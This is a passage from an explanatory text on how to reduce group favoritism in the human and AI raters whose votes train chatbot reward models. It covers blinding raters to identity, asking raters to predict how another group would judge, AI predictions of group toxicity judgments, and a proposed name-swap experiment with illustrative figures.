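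Blinding works best when identity is easy to remove and irrelevant to the decision. It fails when other details, such as postal codes, can reveal what the developer has hidden. Hertwig and colleagues describe an algorithm that selected patients for extra care without data on their race, using past medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals had spent less on them, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

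Human raters can also pick up such clues. An A resident who reads that "one district" has higher unemployment may well know which one it is. Suppose A raters lean by 1 toward their own district and guess the beneficiary correctly 80 percent of the time. When the answers are equally good, they choose the one that helps A with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269 = 0.639$$

That corresponds to a lean of 0.57, so more than half the bias remains. A developer could check for this by asking raters, after they vote, which district they thought each answer would help.

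Hiding identity can also remove information that matters. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores gender overestimates women's risk, which keeps too many of them in jail before trial. Similarly, a rater who doesn't know which district "B" stands for can't point out that its only other training center has closed. Raters can't make some judgments at all without knowing the identity, such as whether a joke insults Muslims.

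Where blinding is suitable, the chatbot's eventual users can still see the names. A developer could show raters the masked answers and then restore the names before training the reward model, putting A and B in each role equally often. The names would then have no connection with winning in the preference data. The reward model could still keep any bias it inherited from its pretraining text.

### Judging as another group would

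A developer with few B raters might try to get impartial ratings by asking A raters how people in B would judge an answer. This requires knowledge that the veil of ignorance doesn't, because raters have to predict what other people actually think rather than consider what they themselves would want in another position.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, analyze two ways this can go wrong. An A rater may picture an unrepresentative set of B residents, such as those who commute to A. The rater may then misread how even those people would react, by assuming they share A's standards. If these errors have average sizes $\mu_r$ and $\mu_p$, the squared bias is

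$$(\mu_r+\mu_p)^2 = \mu_r^2+\mu_p^2+2\mu_r\mu_p$$

The last term is positive when the errors are in the same direction, which Amin and colleagues expect when people judge for a group they don't belong to. Suppose 60 percent of B residents would approve of an answer, and each of the two errors lowers the A rater's estimate by 10 points. The rater then estimates 40 percent, and the squared bias is 400, twice what it would be without the last term.

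Asking more raters helps only with the errors they don't share. For an average of $k$ estimates, the expected squared error is

$$\mu^2+\gamma V+\frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

where $\mu$ is the total bias, $V$ is how much individual estimates vary around it, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between raters' remaining errors. With a bias of 20 points, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the typical error is 32 points for one rater and 23 for ten. Even an unlimited number of raters would still be off by more than 21 points.

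Amin and colleagues tested people's predictions with 120 online comments, each judged for toxicity by at least 50 members of the relevant gender group. Other participants guessed what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call each comment toxic, and they tended to guess too low. They were less accurate when predicting for another gender, especially when women predicted men's judgments. This fits the idea that the two errors compound, but the experiment doesn't measure them separately, so it can't confirm that they do.

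AI models often did better. For women's judgments, a single estimate from a large model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own votes. That accuracy is modest. If 60 percent of women find a comment toxic, one yes-or-no vote is a very crude estimate of that percentage, and the average of three to five votes is still typically off by 22 to 28 points. The models' advantage is greatest when a developer can afford only a few human ratings or can't recruit members of the group at all.

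The models did worse on narrowly defined groups, such as Black women with college degrees, and generally on less common ones. Their errors also varied with the wording of the prompt. Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made it less accurate, because it began to apply a general definition of toxicity instead of predicting what the group would say. A model that gives nearly the same wrong answer every time can look reliable, and collecting more of its answers won't expose the error.

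Favoritism depends on the difference between groups, so predicting each group's judgments accurately isn't enough to measure it. If 50 percent of men and 60 percent of women call a comment toxic, a model that predicts 55 percent for both is off by only 5 points for each group but misses the 10-point difference entirely. When Amin and colleagues tested predictions of how men's and non-binary people's judgments differed from comment to comment, humans were more accurate than most of the models.

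Occhipinti and colleagues got worse results when they told models to answer as members of a minority group. Predicting a group's average is easier than answering as one of its members, so a developer who uses AI to estimate a group's views should ask what percentage of the group would give a particular answer.

AI raters can also have their own idea of a fair division. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models from 2024 to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In one problem, 32.6 percent of human participants proposed the division that left everyone equally satisfied. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and three other models never did. When given a list of possible divisions for that problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose that division more than 80 percent of the time. Raters compare finished answers, so they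 may avoid some of the difficulty these models had in constructing a fair division.

The models' answers also changed when the prompt made them one of the recipients, sometimes in their own favor and sometimes against it. The humans' answers showed no significant change. Newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that an AI rater's prompt shouldn't give the rater a role in the dispute.

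### Testing an instruction on preference data

None of these experiments gave people an impartiality instruction and then had them compare chatbot answers. To test whether one works, a developer could give it to a random half of the A raters and a random half of the B raters. The developer would also need two versions of each preference pair. In one, for example, answer 1 gives A 60 places because of its unemployment, and answer 2 gives B 60 because its residents have waited longer. The other version swaps the two names and changes nothing else. Each rater would see only one version, so that the swap doesn't reveal the purpose of the test.

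Suppose answer 1 is better by $q$ and a rater leans toward A by $\theta$. The log-odds of choosing answer 1 are $q+\theta$ when it helps A and $q-\theta$ when it helps B. Half the difference is $\theta$. With invented results, an instruction that halved the bias would look like this:

| Raters | Choose answer 1 when it helps A | Choose answer 1 when it helps B | Lean toward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no instruction | 80% | 35% | 1.0 |
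| A, told to be fair | 71% | 48% | 0.5 |
| B, no instruction | 35% | 80% | −1.0 |
| B, told to be fair | 48% | 71% | −0.5 |

The swap would also reveal a bias that both groups share, which can't be told apart from quality in ordinary votes. If everyone leaned toward A, both groups would choose answer 1 more often when it helped A, even though it gave the same reasons. The swap works only if raters know nothing about the real districts that justifies treating them differently. Fictional facts that fit either district equally well would help, as long as raters accept them.

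Real leans are probably smaller than those in the table. Detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 with 80 percent power would take about 2,100 votes, each from a different person. Several votes from one person would add less information because that person's habits would affect all of them.

Raters who don't get the impartiality instruction should get a different one of similar length, such as a request to read carefully, because any extra instruction might make people more attentive. In some pairs, one answer should be clearly better, to check whether raters told to be fair split their votes evenly or favor the other district to prove their impartiality. A further group could do the veil exercise, and another could see masked names. Repeating the test a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasts through ordinary work.

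The developer should then train a separate reward model on each group's votes, because halving the raters' bias may reduce the chatbot's bias by much less than half. This happened in the 70/30 pool when the penalty was weak.
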